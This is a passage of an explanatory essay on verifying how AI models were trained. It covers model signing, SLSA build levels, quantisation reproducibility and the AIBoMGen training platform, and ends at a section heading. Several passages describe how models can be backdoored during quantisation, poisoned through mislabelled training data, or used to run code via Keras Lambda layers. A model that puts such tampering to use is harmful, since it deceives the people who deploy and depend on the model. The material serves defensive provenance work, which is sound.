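# Where to put the root of trust for AI training provenance: hardware enclaves, platform signatures or neutral observers

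## What has to be trusted when a training record is checked

Training provenance is the history of how a machine-learning model was made, consisting of the data, code, settings and machines used. A provenance record documents this history so that somebody else can check it. Developers have mostly supplied it as free text in model cards, documentation pages that they write themselves and post beside the model. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that nothing prevents a publisher from lying in a model card. The EU's AI Act now requires detailed documentation, but that does not guarantee that the documentation is true.

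For example, a firm that sells a model to a hospital might start from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The firm owns no GPUs (the processors that do most AI training), so it rents them from a cloud company. It tells the hospital that it used only licensed data. The firm is the trainer, the cloud service that runs the job is the platform, and the hospital is the verifier. A regulator or a journal could be the verifier instead.

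The firm could lie in four ways:

- Undeclared data: it also trained on scraped patient records, or on the questions of the very test the hospital uses to choose a supplier, and left them off the list.
- Swapped weights: an auditor approves one model and the firm delivers another.
- Skipped steps: the record lists data, or a whole stage of training, that the firm never ran.
- A false compute figure: the firm used more computing power, or less, than it reports.

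*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024), a joint project of the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security, describes partial training sets, models swapped after an audit, and commercial pressure to under-report how much training went into a product. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, treat secretly skipping data as a separate attack and design a test for it.

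### Why the finished weights are not enough

The hospital receives a file of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code.

Statistical tests can recover some information from the file. In a membership inference test, the tester measures how well the model predicts a given text and treats unusually good prediction as a sign that the text was in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that such a test cannot prove that a production model was trained on a text. A convincing test needs a low false positive rate, meaning a small chance of accusing a developer who never used the text. To know that rate, the tester would have to find out how the model would have behaved without the text, but an outsider has neither the rest of the training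 set nor the money to train a model without it. Testers often try the test instead on texts that appeared after training ended, which the model cannot have seen. But newer texts differ from older ones in their dates and subjects, so the test may only be detecting a text's age.

Zhang and colleagues accept three exceptions: random markers that the data's owner added before publication, watermarks, and long passages that the model reproduces. Suppose a publisher adds a nine-digit number to an article as a random marker, chosen from the billion possible ones. If the model never trained on the article, that number is no more likely than any other to be among the *k* numbers that the model rates most probable. The false positive rate is therefore at most *k* divided by a billion, or one in a million when *k* = 1,000.

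This helps a copyright owner who already has a suspicion, but does little for the hospital, which wants to know that no other data was used in training. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) make the same criticism of tests that look for signs of memorisation during a run. Evidence that the model learned the declared data does not rule out that it was trained on other data too.

A verifier could instead repeat the training and compare the resulting weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on policing large training runs, describes the weights as the "nearly-deterministic result" of the settings, the random seed and the sequence of data. The verifier would need all of these, but developers would probably refuse to hand them over, according to the paper.

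Checking this way is also expensive. Choi and colleagues estimate that a government doing so would have to spend as much on computing as every AI developer combined. That objection is strongest for models trained from scratch. A single fine-tuning job is far smaller, and the hospital might be able to afford to check it. Somebody would still have to decide how much difference between the final weights to accept, because hardware noise prevents even two honest runs from producing exactly the same ones.

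A rerun can also succeed on a false record. In a simple example from Choi and colleagues, a trainer declares that the weights started at their final values. The hospital would catch this because the starting model is public. It would have more trouble catching a firm that creates training examples to push the weights in a direction it chose.

Aguirre and Millet argue that open code and open data don't prove how a model was trained unless something ties them to that model's particular weights. They propose that a trusted system or third party record and certify each step of training.

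### Hashes, signatures, attestations and logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. In practice, any change to the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. So the firm publishes the hash of its model, and the hospital hashes the file it received and compares the two hashes. Meiklejohn and colleagues needed only about a second on a large server to hash the 30-gigabyte files of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

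Hashes are also usually used to build commitments, which let the firm fix its dataset without showing it. The firm publishes the commitment before training and opens it later to an auditor. According to Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, the commitment must reveal nothing about the data, and the firm must be unable to open it to different data afterwards.

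A digital signature ties a message to a key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key can make one. Even someone who has collected many signed messages cannot sign a new one without it. If the firm signs the model's hash, the hospital knows that whoever holds the firm's private key approved that file.

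A measurement is a hash of software or data, used to detect later changes. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe a chain of measurements in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the machine, that program measures the core of the operating system, and so on. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers, can store the results. If the rented machine starts with an altered operating system, the stored value no longer matches the expected one.

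An attestation is a signed statement of measurements. In hardware attestation, the signing key traces back to the chip's maker. Birkholz and colleagues compare one arrangement to a passport. A citizen shows papers to an agency, which issues a passport, and immigration officers then rely on it without rechecking the papers.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested the mechanism on records of AI agents' actions. The checking program accepted a fresh attestation with the expected values and flagged one in which the measurement standing in for the model had changed. It rejected an old attestation that was sent again and a forged record attached to a genuine attestation. The trial used a software-emulated TPM, so the result supports the protocol but doesn't show how secure a real chip would be.

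A transparency log is a public, append-only list of signed records in which anyone can detect later changes. The best-known example followed the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. Such certificates now go into public logs, where website owners can look for any they never requested. Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that the log helps owners find bad certificates but does not prevent them. The hospital could use a log to find out whether the firm had signed two different files as the same version of its model.

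### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A hash shows that a file has not changed since a certain moment, and a signature shows that a particular party vouches for it, as long as the key stays private. The hospital cares most about whether a certain process, run on certain data, produced the file, and neither tool establishes that. If the firm trains on stolen records, hashes the result and signs it together with a list of licensed datasets, the hash and signature will both still verify.

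Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that their signing scheme gives a user no information about how a model was made. Sokolov describes the weakness of any self-report as "the witness is also the suspect", and compares a signed software log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. A flight recorder is stronger evidence because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. Evidence for a claim about how a model was trained has to come from a person or device that the firm does not control, and that either was present during the training or can re-examine it.

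Even a perfect record would settle only part of the hospital's question. It would list exactly which files went into the training, but a chip cannot attest that the firm held valid licences for them, because that depends on contracts.

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the witness. It convinces a checker that a computation followed its stated rules without revealing the inputs. Liu and Sharma judge such methods usually too slow to be practical. They cite a system that takes less than a second per update, but for a model of only 10 million parameters, and the hospital's model would probably have billions. As of 2025, Balan and colleagues knew of no implementation that covered the whole path from raw data to a model's output. So for ordinary fine-tuning jobs, the hospital still has to take something on trust.

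### The root of trust and its three candidates

The root of trust is the party, key or device that a checker must trust because nothing else in the system verifies it. Definitions in computer security are similar. NIST's *roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, includes the wording "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the industry specification for TPMs, describes roots as elements that "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". A buyer can still use certificates and expert evaluation to find out how a root was built. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice that somebody makes and can make poorly, from trustworthiness, a quality of the thing trusted.

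Most of this literature is about hardware. The Trusted Computing Group's *What is a Root-of-Trust (RoT)?* describes a component, often a chip, that keeps keys away from the system software that attackers usually target. For training records, the root of trust could be a hardware enclave, but it could also be a platform's signature or a neutral observer.

The platform is the natural first choice for the root of trust because it already runs the job. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype in which the platform signs an AI bill of materials for every job. This is a machine-readable inventory of the data, software and settings behind a model. The hospital then has to assume that the platform records what really happened and keeps its signing key safe (the honest-platform assumption).

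A hardware enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can report which program is running. It is appealing as a root of trust because neither the firm nor the cloud company made the chip. But the chip's maker is also a third party, so Aguirre and Millet, whose own prototype uses TPMs, seem to overstate the case when they write that modern hardware makes it possible to certify training without relying on a trusted third party. Sokolov is closer to the truth in holding that hardware attestation moves the question of trust without removing it. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists what users of current enclaves have to believe, including that the design is secure, that nobody leaked the chip's root secret during manufacture, and that an attacker who has the chip cannot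 extract the secret cheaply. It also warns that one malicious employee could compromise a component used in many products.

A neutral observer is a party with no stake in the result that watches the run, or examines evidence from it, and vouches for what it finds. The hospital might appoint an auditor to replay some of the training steps and check that they give the recorded result. The auditor needs access to do this, and Choi and colleagues assume one who may see the training data and the weights and will keep them secret. That is a lot to ask of a firm whose business depends on both.

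One system can combine a platform signature, an enclave and a neutral observer, because each concerns a different part of trust. Choosing the platform settles who signs the record. An enclave protects the signing program and its key from the people who operate the machine. Neutrality depends on who has an interest in the result. A system that is strong on one may be weak on another. Vandendriessche and colleagues call their platform both a "neutral, third-party observer" and the root of trust, but a platform is neutral only if its operator gains nothing from a flattering record. A cloud company that depends on the training firm's business may not meet that condition, and a platform that the firm runs for itself does not. The researchers suggest that a governmental consumer protection agency could back the service, which would help with the conflict of interest, and their design allows an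 enclave to be added around the training machines later.

### Three questions for every system

Labels such as "hardware-backed" or "third-party" settle rather little, then. For any particular system the hospital would do better to ask:

1. Who can still lie unnoticed?
2. What equipment or workflow does the system require?
3. What is lost if its key leaks?

The answer about lying can differ for each of the four lies. Swapped weights are the easiest to catch, because the hospital can compare the hash of the delivered file with the hash of the one the auditor approved. Undeclared data is much harder to catch, because the record has to be complete as well as accurate. The requirements matter because a guarantee is no use to the hospital if it needs a processor the cloud company does not rent out or training software the firm cannot use.

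The damage from a leaked key depends on how many records rely on it. A thief with the firm's key can sign false records in the firm's name. A thief with the platform's key can do so for every customer of the platform, and a thief with the key a manufacturer uses to certify its chips can do so for machines that do not exist. A verifier can limit this last risk. Birkholz and colleagues explain that it can store the keys of specific devices instead of the manufacturer's key, and so trust only those devices. They add that this is often important because physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible. The hospital would then have to maintain a current list of the machines the firm trains on, even though the firm rents them from somebody else.

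## Model signing: what a publisher's signature proves

Some publishers already sign the models they release, and a signature is the only provenance tool a buyer can find on a model today. If the firm signed its model, the hospital would receive the model files with a small signature file, and could check the files against the signature before running anything.

The main format is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer present it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025).

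### How the format works

A model is rarely a single file. The weights come with configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads, and a change to any of these can alter how the model behaves. OMS therefore puts one signature on the whole collection:

1. The signing program hashes each file. It can hash a very large file in portions, so that several processors share the work.
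2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, arranged in a standard form so that the same files always give the same manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest, either with a private key that it stores or with a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, an open-source signing project.
4. If the publisher uses Sigstore, the program also enters the signature in a public transparency log called Rekor.
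5. The recipient checks that the signature comes from the expected publisher, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

The signature is stored in a separate file, so the publisher does not have to change the model's format. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, explains that a recipient who needs only some of the model's files can check just those.

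With the short-lived certificate, the firm relies on a login instead of a stored key. An engineer at the firm signs in through an identity provider such as Google, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a newly made key to that account and expires within minutes. The hospital has to know which account to expect, because anybody with an account can produce a valid signature.

A thief can use a stolen long-term key until the firm notices the theft and revokes it, whereas a stolen Sigstore key becomes useless almost at once. Someone who takes over the engineer's account can still request a new Sigstore certificate, but the log would at least give the firm a chance to spot a signature it never made. With Sigstore, the hospital must also trust the identity provider and Sigstore's certificate authority. An organisation whose machines have no internet access will probably need stored keys,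 because signing through Sigstore depends on public servers.

A signature also protects the files only after they are signed. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that a malicious insider could alter a model between training and publication, and recommends signing as early as possible.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* places the signing step just before publication. One of its examples is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature on that model proves that NVIDIA published those files, but is not evidence of anything Meta did during training. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, as another hub that has integrated the signing format.

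Signature checking has lagged behind signing. NVIDIA's NIM containers, which package a model with the software that runs it, automatically compare the downloaded files with stored checksums. To check the signature, a customer has to follow a separate procedure in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*: find the right version in the NGC catalogue, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run a command. In this procedure the certificate comes from NGC's servers, so an attacker who controlled them could replace all three files together. A careful customer would want a copy of the certificate from another source.

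The same gap exists in KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on Kubernetes, which manages programs across a cluster of machines. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) says that enforcing signatures on downloaded models "remains manual". Kubernetes operators can have container images checked before a program starts, but KServe usually downloads the model after that, from a storage bucket or a model hub. The check therefore doesn't cover the weights, and if somebody has replaced the model in the bucket, KServe will serve the replacement.

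Red Hat ships an add-on that verifies model signatures before a program starts, but an operator has to label each program it should cover. Kliukovkin, a KServe contributor, has proposed building the check into the component that downloads the model. The proposal was still under review when the paper came out in July 2026.

Computing time is a minor obstacle. In Kliukovkin's tests on a 140-gigabyte file, hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing in a separate pass afterwards added 53%. The tests did not measure the time needed to check the signature itself, which doesn't grow with the size of the model.

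An automatic check would also have to refuse unsigned models, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. The attacker can also replace the current model with an older one that the publisher signed, perhaps one with a known flaw. To prevent this, Kliukovkin's design checks the signer, the model's name and, where possible, its version.

### Adding claims about training

A publisher can sign statements about a model as well as its files. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three kinds of claim about a file: that it has a certain hash, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a test score. Each claim is qualified "as attested by identity A". The buyer decides whether to trust A, and can withdraw that trust if A turns out to have lied. This works well when lies are discovered, but it gives the hospital much less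 protection against undeclared training data, which may never be discovered.

Such claims usually go in a statement defined by in-toto, an open framework for recording how software is made. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* requires each statement to list the files it applies to, with their hashes, followed by the type of claim and its content. OMS already stores its manifest in this form, so a publisher could in principle add a dataset list to the same signed statement.

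Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a fuller set of claims about training and release. The trainer's side would sign them through Sigstore and tie them to the model's hash, so that nobody could move a favourable record from one model to another. The paper does not specify who must fill in each claim. In an ordinary pipeline, the sources would probably be these:

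| Claim | Likely source | Can anybody else confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the released files | Publisher | Yes, by hashing the files again |
| Datasets, their versions and the sampling rules | Trainer | No, unless somebody observed what the run read |
| Training scripts and configuration | Trainer | Only if a separate platform launched the job |
| Software versions and type of processor | Trainer's machines | Only if somebody else controls the machines |
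| Learning rate, batch size and random seeds | Trainer | No, and the record may hold only their hashes |
| Start and end times, checksum of the training log | Trainer's machines | Only if a separate platform kept the time |
| Malware scans | Publisher | Yes, by scanning the files again |
| Results of basic tests | Publisher | Yes, with access to the same tests |

The hospital can independently confirm facts mainly about the finished files. It has to take the trainer's word for the training history unless another party generated the claims. AIBoMGen has the training platform generate them, while Atlas and Laminator use hardware enclaves to produce evidence for the record. A signed claim is still more useful than an unsigned model card because the firm cannot quietly rewrite it later or easily deny having made it, which could matter to a regulator or a court.

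Tan and colleagues want organisations to enforce these claims at a "promotion gate", a checkpoint that admits, quarantines or blocks a model before anyone trains with it or deploys it. In their example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and is in a file format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing. It would be good at catching unsigned models, dangerous file formats and claims that belong to another file, but it would pass a false dataset list with a valid signature. This is a position paper that plans an evaluation, so it has no results yet on how often the gate would catch an attack or delay a harmless model.

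### When the build platform writes the record

Software has a similar problem, because users usually receive a finished program and cannot tell from the file whether it came from the published source code. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF specification, addresses this by having the service that builds the program write the provenance record. SLSA is mainly for software but allows use with any digital file, so a training job could count as a build.

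In SLSA's model, a customer starts a job by giving the platform some settings and inputs. The platform's control plane, the part that manages jobs and that customers cannot alter, fetches the first inputs and sets up an isolated environment. The customer's own code then runs there and can do whatever it likes, including downloading more files. At the higher levels, the control plane afterwards writes and signs a description of the job. SLSA's *Build* specification sets out four levels:

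- Level 0 has no requirements.
- Level 1 requires a record of who built the file, by what process and from what main input. The record need not be complete or signed, and forging it is trivial.
- Level 2 requires a hosted platform that generates and signs the record itself. Forgery now takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one.
- Level 3 requires the platform to keep jobs from influencing one another and to keep the signing key out of reach of the customer's code. A forger would have to exploit a vulnerability that is beyond most attackers.

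Level 3 would be a real improvement on a record that the firm writes itself. If the cloud company ran the training job at this level, the firm could not simply edit the record, or take the signing key and sign a different record.

However, it would not stop most of the lies the firm could tell. SLSA's *Verifying build platforms* describes the adversary as someone who wants to slip unofficial behaviour into a product undetected. That fits a hacker or a rogue employee, but in the hospital's case the suspect is the producer, who decides what the official process is. The firm could write a training script that downloads extra data halfway through, or one that downloads finished weights and trains nothing. The platform would accurately record that it had run the script. The hospital would discover the trick only by reading the script, and might miss it even then if the script fetched its instructions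 from elsewhere.

The list of inputs is no safeguard either, because under SLSA, platforms need only make it complete on a "best-effort" basis. An early draft had a fourth level that required the platform to list every input and block any others. The current version leaves this requirement as a possible future addition. It is the most important part for training, since a hidden dataset is an unlisted input.

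The reliability of a signature also depends on the build platform. Compromised build systems have put valid signatures on malicious software, as in the SolarWinds attack. The Coalition for Secure AI also cites that attack as a case of signed malware, but attributes it to a leaked key. SLSA's motto is "trust platforms, verify artifacts", and it advises customers to assess a platform before relying on it. SLSA is also drafting separate levels for checking the build environment itself, which would cover the system image that a job starts from and the machine it runs on. These levels were still in development when version 1.2 of the specification came out in November 2025.

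### The signed weights and the weights people run

Even when a publisher signs honestly, the signature may not cover the file a user runs. Publishers usually release each weight as a 16-bit number. To fit a model on a smaller machine, people often quantise it, which means rounding the weights to fewer bits, commonly about four. Someone other than the publisher usually does this, and the resulting file has a different hash, so the publisher's signature doesn't apply to it.

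If the person who quantised the model signs the new file, the signature proves only who made it, as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. A dishonest signer could add a backdoor during quantisation, and the signature would still be valid. To connect the new file to the signed original, a checker has to repeat the quantisation and get identical bytes. This approach has worked for software, where independent rebuilds now reproduce over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux.

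Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, the largest model-sharing site. GGUF is a popular format for quantised models. Of the 198 repositories that contained suitable files, none recorded everything a checker would need. The original weights and any calibration data were available for at most 148. All 198 lacked a record of the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and settings behind the quantising program. GGUF has no field for these details, and the model cards did not provide them either. Only 19 model cards named the release of the quantising program.

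So the zero is a finding about record-keeping, and it follows partly from the file format. Some of these files can still be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried with eight files from four repositories whose publisher discloses more than most. Using the model card alone, they reproduced one. After supplying two missing details, they reproduced seven of the eight on x86 processors and five on Arm.

One of those details was the recipe, which sets how many bits each part of the model gets. The other was how the compiler handles a multiplication followed by an addition. Some processors fuse the two operations and round once, while others round twice. The difference in rounding can lead the program to choose another scale for a block of weights, which changes the stored numbers. Turning the fusing off made the outputs identical across both types of processor in the main test. This raised perplexity,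 a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 0.06%, which was within the margin of error. As of September 2026, llama.cpp, the program that most of this work relies on, had not yet made the change its default.

Calibration was harder to reproduce. Many quantisers first run the model on sample text to estimate which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai repeated this for one model with the same text, but none of the 186 sets of values exactly matched the published ones. When they quantised the model with their own values, 141 of its 335 tensors (blocks of weights) came out different. Whoever quantises a model therefore has to publish the calibration values as well as the sample text if others are to reproduce the result.

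Accepting a file that is only close to the expected one leaves room for tampering, though it is easier than requiring an exact match. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about two million small, evenly scattered edits could pass as ordinary differences between machines. A much smaller targeted edit made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of the statistical tests caught it. If the file must be reproduced exactly, even a single edit can be detected because it changes the hash.

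Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever quantises a model sign a list of all the inputs, including the environment, and that independent rebuilders post their results in a public log. This would bring in neutral observers with fairly little effort, since quantising a model takes far less work than training it. The scheme would not catch a publisher who prepares the original weights so that the model misbehaves only after quantisation, because an honest rebuilder would reproduce the same bad model.

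### The four lies and a signed model

Even if the firm signs its model with OMS and attaches a full set of training claims, the hospital still needs the auditor's hash of the approved model to catch swapped weights, because the firm can also sign a substitute. If the hospital runs a quantised copy, either the auditor has to approve that copy or somebody has to reproduce it from the approved original.

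The firm can still train on data it doesn't declare, because it writes the dataset list itself. A Level 3 platform run by the cloud company would make lying on that list riskier, since the record would point to the script that ran, which an auditor might read.

The firm can also claim to have run a training stage that it skipped. For example, if the skipped stage was meant to make the model refuse dangerous requests, the hospital might notice by testing the model, but a failed test could equally mean the firm did the training badly.

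A firm could give a false compute figure about as easily. SLSA requires a record of the builder, the process and the main input, but not of computing power. The cloud company knows how many processors it rented to the firm and for how long, and could sign a statement of both. But that statement would cover only one supplier, and the firm may also have trained on someone else's machines.

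## AIBoMGen: a training platform that observes the run and signs the record

On a build platform that follows SLSA, the firm can still hide data because it writes the training script. AIBoMGen, a prototype from Ghent University, uses its own training code instead. The firm uploads a dataset, a starting model and some settings, and the platform trains the model, records what it used and signs the record. The firm therefore has no script that could fetch another dataset partway through training.

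Vandendriessche and colleagues open-sourced the code in June 2025 as part of a master's dissertation and published their paper in January 2026. They offer the system as a reference design and say it is not ready for production use.

### AI bills of materials in practice

The AI bill of materials grew out of the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components. When someone finds a flaw in a component, an organisation with good SBOMs can quickly look up which of its programs contain it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) calls identifying components "the starting point for most cybersecurity programs". A model's components include its datasets, its starting model and the software that trained it. The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for these components.

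Governments have begun to describe what such a list should contain. In May 2026 the G7 countries' cybersecurity working group published a set of minimum elements. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, presents them in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) as guidance on what people can reasonably expect. The elements fall into seven groups, according to TechInformed's *CISA G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements*: the document's own metadata, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

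Adoption has been slow. In a survey that Vandendriessche and colleagues cite, only about half of the respondents had heard of SBOMs. Filling one in by hand is tedious, so several groups have built generators. A tool from OWASP, a software security non-profit, produces an AIBOM for models hosted on Hugging Face and scores how complete it is. But a complete AIBOM can still be false, and the tool does not observe the training. Vandendriessche and colleagues make the same criticism of ALOHA, another generator for Hugging Face models, which relies on the uploaded model reflecting the real training process.

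*AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) describes a generator that works with tools developers already use, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two best-known libraries for training models. Users can add their own plug-ins to collect more information. This is far more convenient than moving to a new platform, but it doesn't help the hospital much, because the firm would run the generator and could write a plug-in to report whatever the firm likes.

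Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security* observes that many of the facts a regulator wants can be reliably captured only during training. SBOMit, a precedent from ordinary software, builds a bill of materials from signed records of each step in making a program (OpenSSF, 2023). It also includes a policy that lists the required steps, so a skipped step is easier to notice. AIBoMGen does something similar for a training run, and only the platform writes the record.

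### From job request to signed record

A job goes through these steps:

1. An engineer at the firm sends the files and settings to the API gateway. The settings include the batch size and the number of epochs, or passes through the data. Customers and verifiers have no other way into the system.
2. A scheduler puts the job in a queue and passes it to a worker, which trains models inside a Docker container, an environment that separates a program from the rest of the machine.
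3. The worker downloads the inputs and trains the model with a preset workflow. It also records the settings, the container image (the package of software that the container starts from) and the use of computing resources.
4. When training ends, the worker hashes the inputs and the outputs, which are the trained model, the performance metrics and the logs. It lists the hashes in an in-toto link file and signs it.
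5. The worker generates an AIBOM in the CycloneDX format, with a reference to the link file, and signs that too.
6. It uploads everything to storage that only the platform can write to, and tells the scheduler that the job is done.

The container has a read-only file system and no administrator rights, which limits what an intruder could change. A separate program regularly scans the container images for known vulnerabilities, and the AIBOM includes a summary of the results. The platform creates an AIBOM for every job, but the firm decides whether to publish it.

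The hospital can check what it receives at four endpoints, which are addresses on the gateway that accept a file and return a result:

- **AIBOM and link file.** The hospital uploads the AIBOM. The platform checks its format and signature, then the link file it refers to.
- **Link file only.** The platform checks the signatures and in-toto's rules about which files a step may use and produce. This suits a verifier who has no AIBOM or has checked it elsewhere.
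- **One file against the link file.** The hospital uploads the link file and, for example, the model. The platform hashes the model and compares the result with the recorded hash.
- **Everything in storage.** The hospital uploads the link file, and the platform fetches every file listed there and hashes it again.

Vandendriessche and colleagues expect a verifier to base its decision on the first check and treat comparisons of individual files as optional. The hospital should still do the third check, because a valid AIBOM doesn't prove anything about the model on the hospital's own server until someone has compared the hashes.

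All four checks run on the platform, so the hospital would be relying on the platform to verify its own record. The platform shares its public key with verifiers, so the hospital could instead check the signatures and hashes on its own computer, which would be a sensible precaution in case somebody had broken into the gateway. The fourth check is harder to replace because it covers the firm's training data. If the firm refuses to hand over that data, the hospital has to accept the platform's answer.

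### Why customers cannot run their own code

The designers considered adding recording tools to the notebooks and pipelines that developers already use, but rejected this because developers could then carry out steps that nobody observed. A customer who can run code on the worker might also switch off the recording, falsify the AIBOM or change the output files. The designers also considered building the system around hardware enclaves from the start, but thought this would tie it too closely to particular hardware.

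The AIBoMGen paper also criticises three systems that rely on hardware. It says Atlas depends on specialised processors, doesn't use a standard AIBOM format and is hard to fit into existing pipelines. It says Laminator reveals too little about the training for an outsider to audit and uses a format that can't be read outside its own tools. It credits AICert with strong protection of the machine but faults it for giving only a coarse view of what happens during a run. The paper also objects that enclave-based systems assume nearly perfect enclaves, although researchers have repeatedly found side channels (ways to infer an enclave's secrets from effects such as timing) in Intel's SGX and TDX.

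The complaints about formats are reasonable, since a hospital's software could read a standard AIBOM more easily. The comparison on flexibility is less one-sided. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that AICert supports only fine-tuning inside a predefined container, but their own system also uses a predefined container and offers a narrower choice of jobs. AIBoMGen also replaces the assumption of a nearly perfect enclave with the assumption that the operator is honest.

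AIBoMGen's locked workflow limits developers to preset TensorFlow jobs for classification and regression (predicting a category or a number) on tables and images. They cannot use custom scripts or new frameworks. The firm could train a model that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal, but it could not fine-tune a large language model until the platform's developers had built and vetted a workflow for that.

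A research laboratory that changes its training code every week could hardly work under a ban on custom code. The firm in the example probably could, because it applies a standard method to its own data, and many commercial fine-tuning services already require little more than a dataset and a few settings. So the lack of a language-model workflow looks like a gap in the prototype, but the ban on custom code is a limit of the approach itself.

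The ban on customer scripts may be stricter than necessary, though. A training platform could enforce a complete list of inputs, as SLSA's early draft proposed, by running the customer's script in a container without internet access and keeping the recorder and the signing key on another machine. The script could then read only the files on the list. An auditor would still have to read the script, since it could ignore half the data or contain some of its own, and the customer's code would have more opportunities to break out of the container. Vandendriessche and colleagues mention stronger containers, such as gVisor and Kata Containers, as a way to reduce the risk of a breakout on their own platform, but they don't discuss using them to let customers run scripts.

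Their longer-term suggestion is a "safe trainer", a training framework with built-in connections that would let outside tools monitor a run. Developers would keep their usual software, and the framework would produce the evidence. The teams behind the major frameworks would have to cooperate, and someone would still have to check that the firm was using an unaltered copy.

### What the record costs to produce

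Making the record takes little time. Vandendriessche and colleagues trained models for 5 to 100 epochs, which took 13 to 231 seconds on average. Generating the AIBOM took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds regardless of the length of the run, or about 3% of the training time for the shortest runs and less than 0.2% for the longest. The AIBOM file grew slightly with larger datasets but remained small compared with the data and the model.

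These are small jobs on one computer with a consumer graphics card, an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060. The timing tests varied the number of epochs, which doesn't change the amount of data to hash. A job with far larger files would take longer to record, but probably not by enough to matter, given how fast Meiklejohn and colleagues could hash an entire language model. The tests also leave out a customer's main expense, rebuilding its training process to fit the platform.

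### What the firm can hide from an honest platform

If the cloud company adds a workflow for language models and runs AIBoMGen honestly, the firm can no longer swap the weights unnoticed, because the AIBOM contains the model's hash. The firm also can't exaggerate the job's number of epochs or understate its computing power, although the record covers only that job, not earlier experiments.

The firm could still use undeclared data, because it supplies the starting model. It could download an open-weight model, train it on the scraped patient records on its own machines, and upload the result as the starting model. A short job on licensed data would then produce an accurate AIBOM. The hospital could catch this by comparing the starting model's hash with the hash of the publisher's original. If the firm had to convert the model to a format that the platform accepts, somebody would first have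 to repeat the conversion on the original, as with a quantised model. If the starting model came from an earlier job on the platform, the hospital would also need the AIBOM for that job. Vandendriessche and colleagues list automatic links between AIBOMs as future work.

The firm could also mix the patient records into a file and label the whole file as licensed, because the platform checks a dataset's structure but not where its contents came from. The hospital is still better off than it would be with a list the firm wrote itself. An auditor with permission to see the data can confirm that a file is the one the worker used, search it for patient records, and know that the job had no other dataset.

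Poisoned data is harder to find. Someone at a company that supplies labelled scans might change the labels on a few so that the model overlooks a certain kind of tumour. The files would have the right format, the training would run normally and the AIBOM would pass every check. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that malicious but valid datasets will evade detection, and suggest adding outside audits or AI tools that look for poisoned data. Once somebody discovered the problem, the hospital could take the dataset hash from the AIBOM and look for it in the records of its other models.

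The most worrying weakness is that a model file can contain code. Keras, the part of TensorFlow that defines models, has a "Lambda layer" that can hold a small program, which may run when somebody loads the model. The firm could use this to run code on the worker even though the gateway accepts no scripts. AIBoMGen turns on TensorFlow's safe loading mode and opens models only in isolated containers, but Vandendriessche and colleagues warn that these measures may not be enough. They recommend checking whether TensorFlow still allows custom code in saved models, and suggest switching to a safer format such as Safetensors, which many Hugging Face models already use.

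A successful attack of this kind could affect more than one job, because the managed container that trains the model in AIBoMGen also hashes the files and signs the record. Malicious code running there might be able to misuse the signing key. SLSA's Level 3 would keep the key out of reach of such code, while AIBoMGen relies on the container having no customer code in it.

### Who operates the neutral observer

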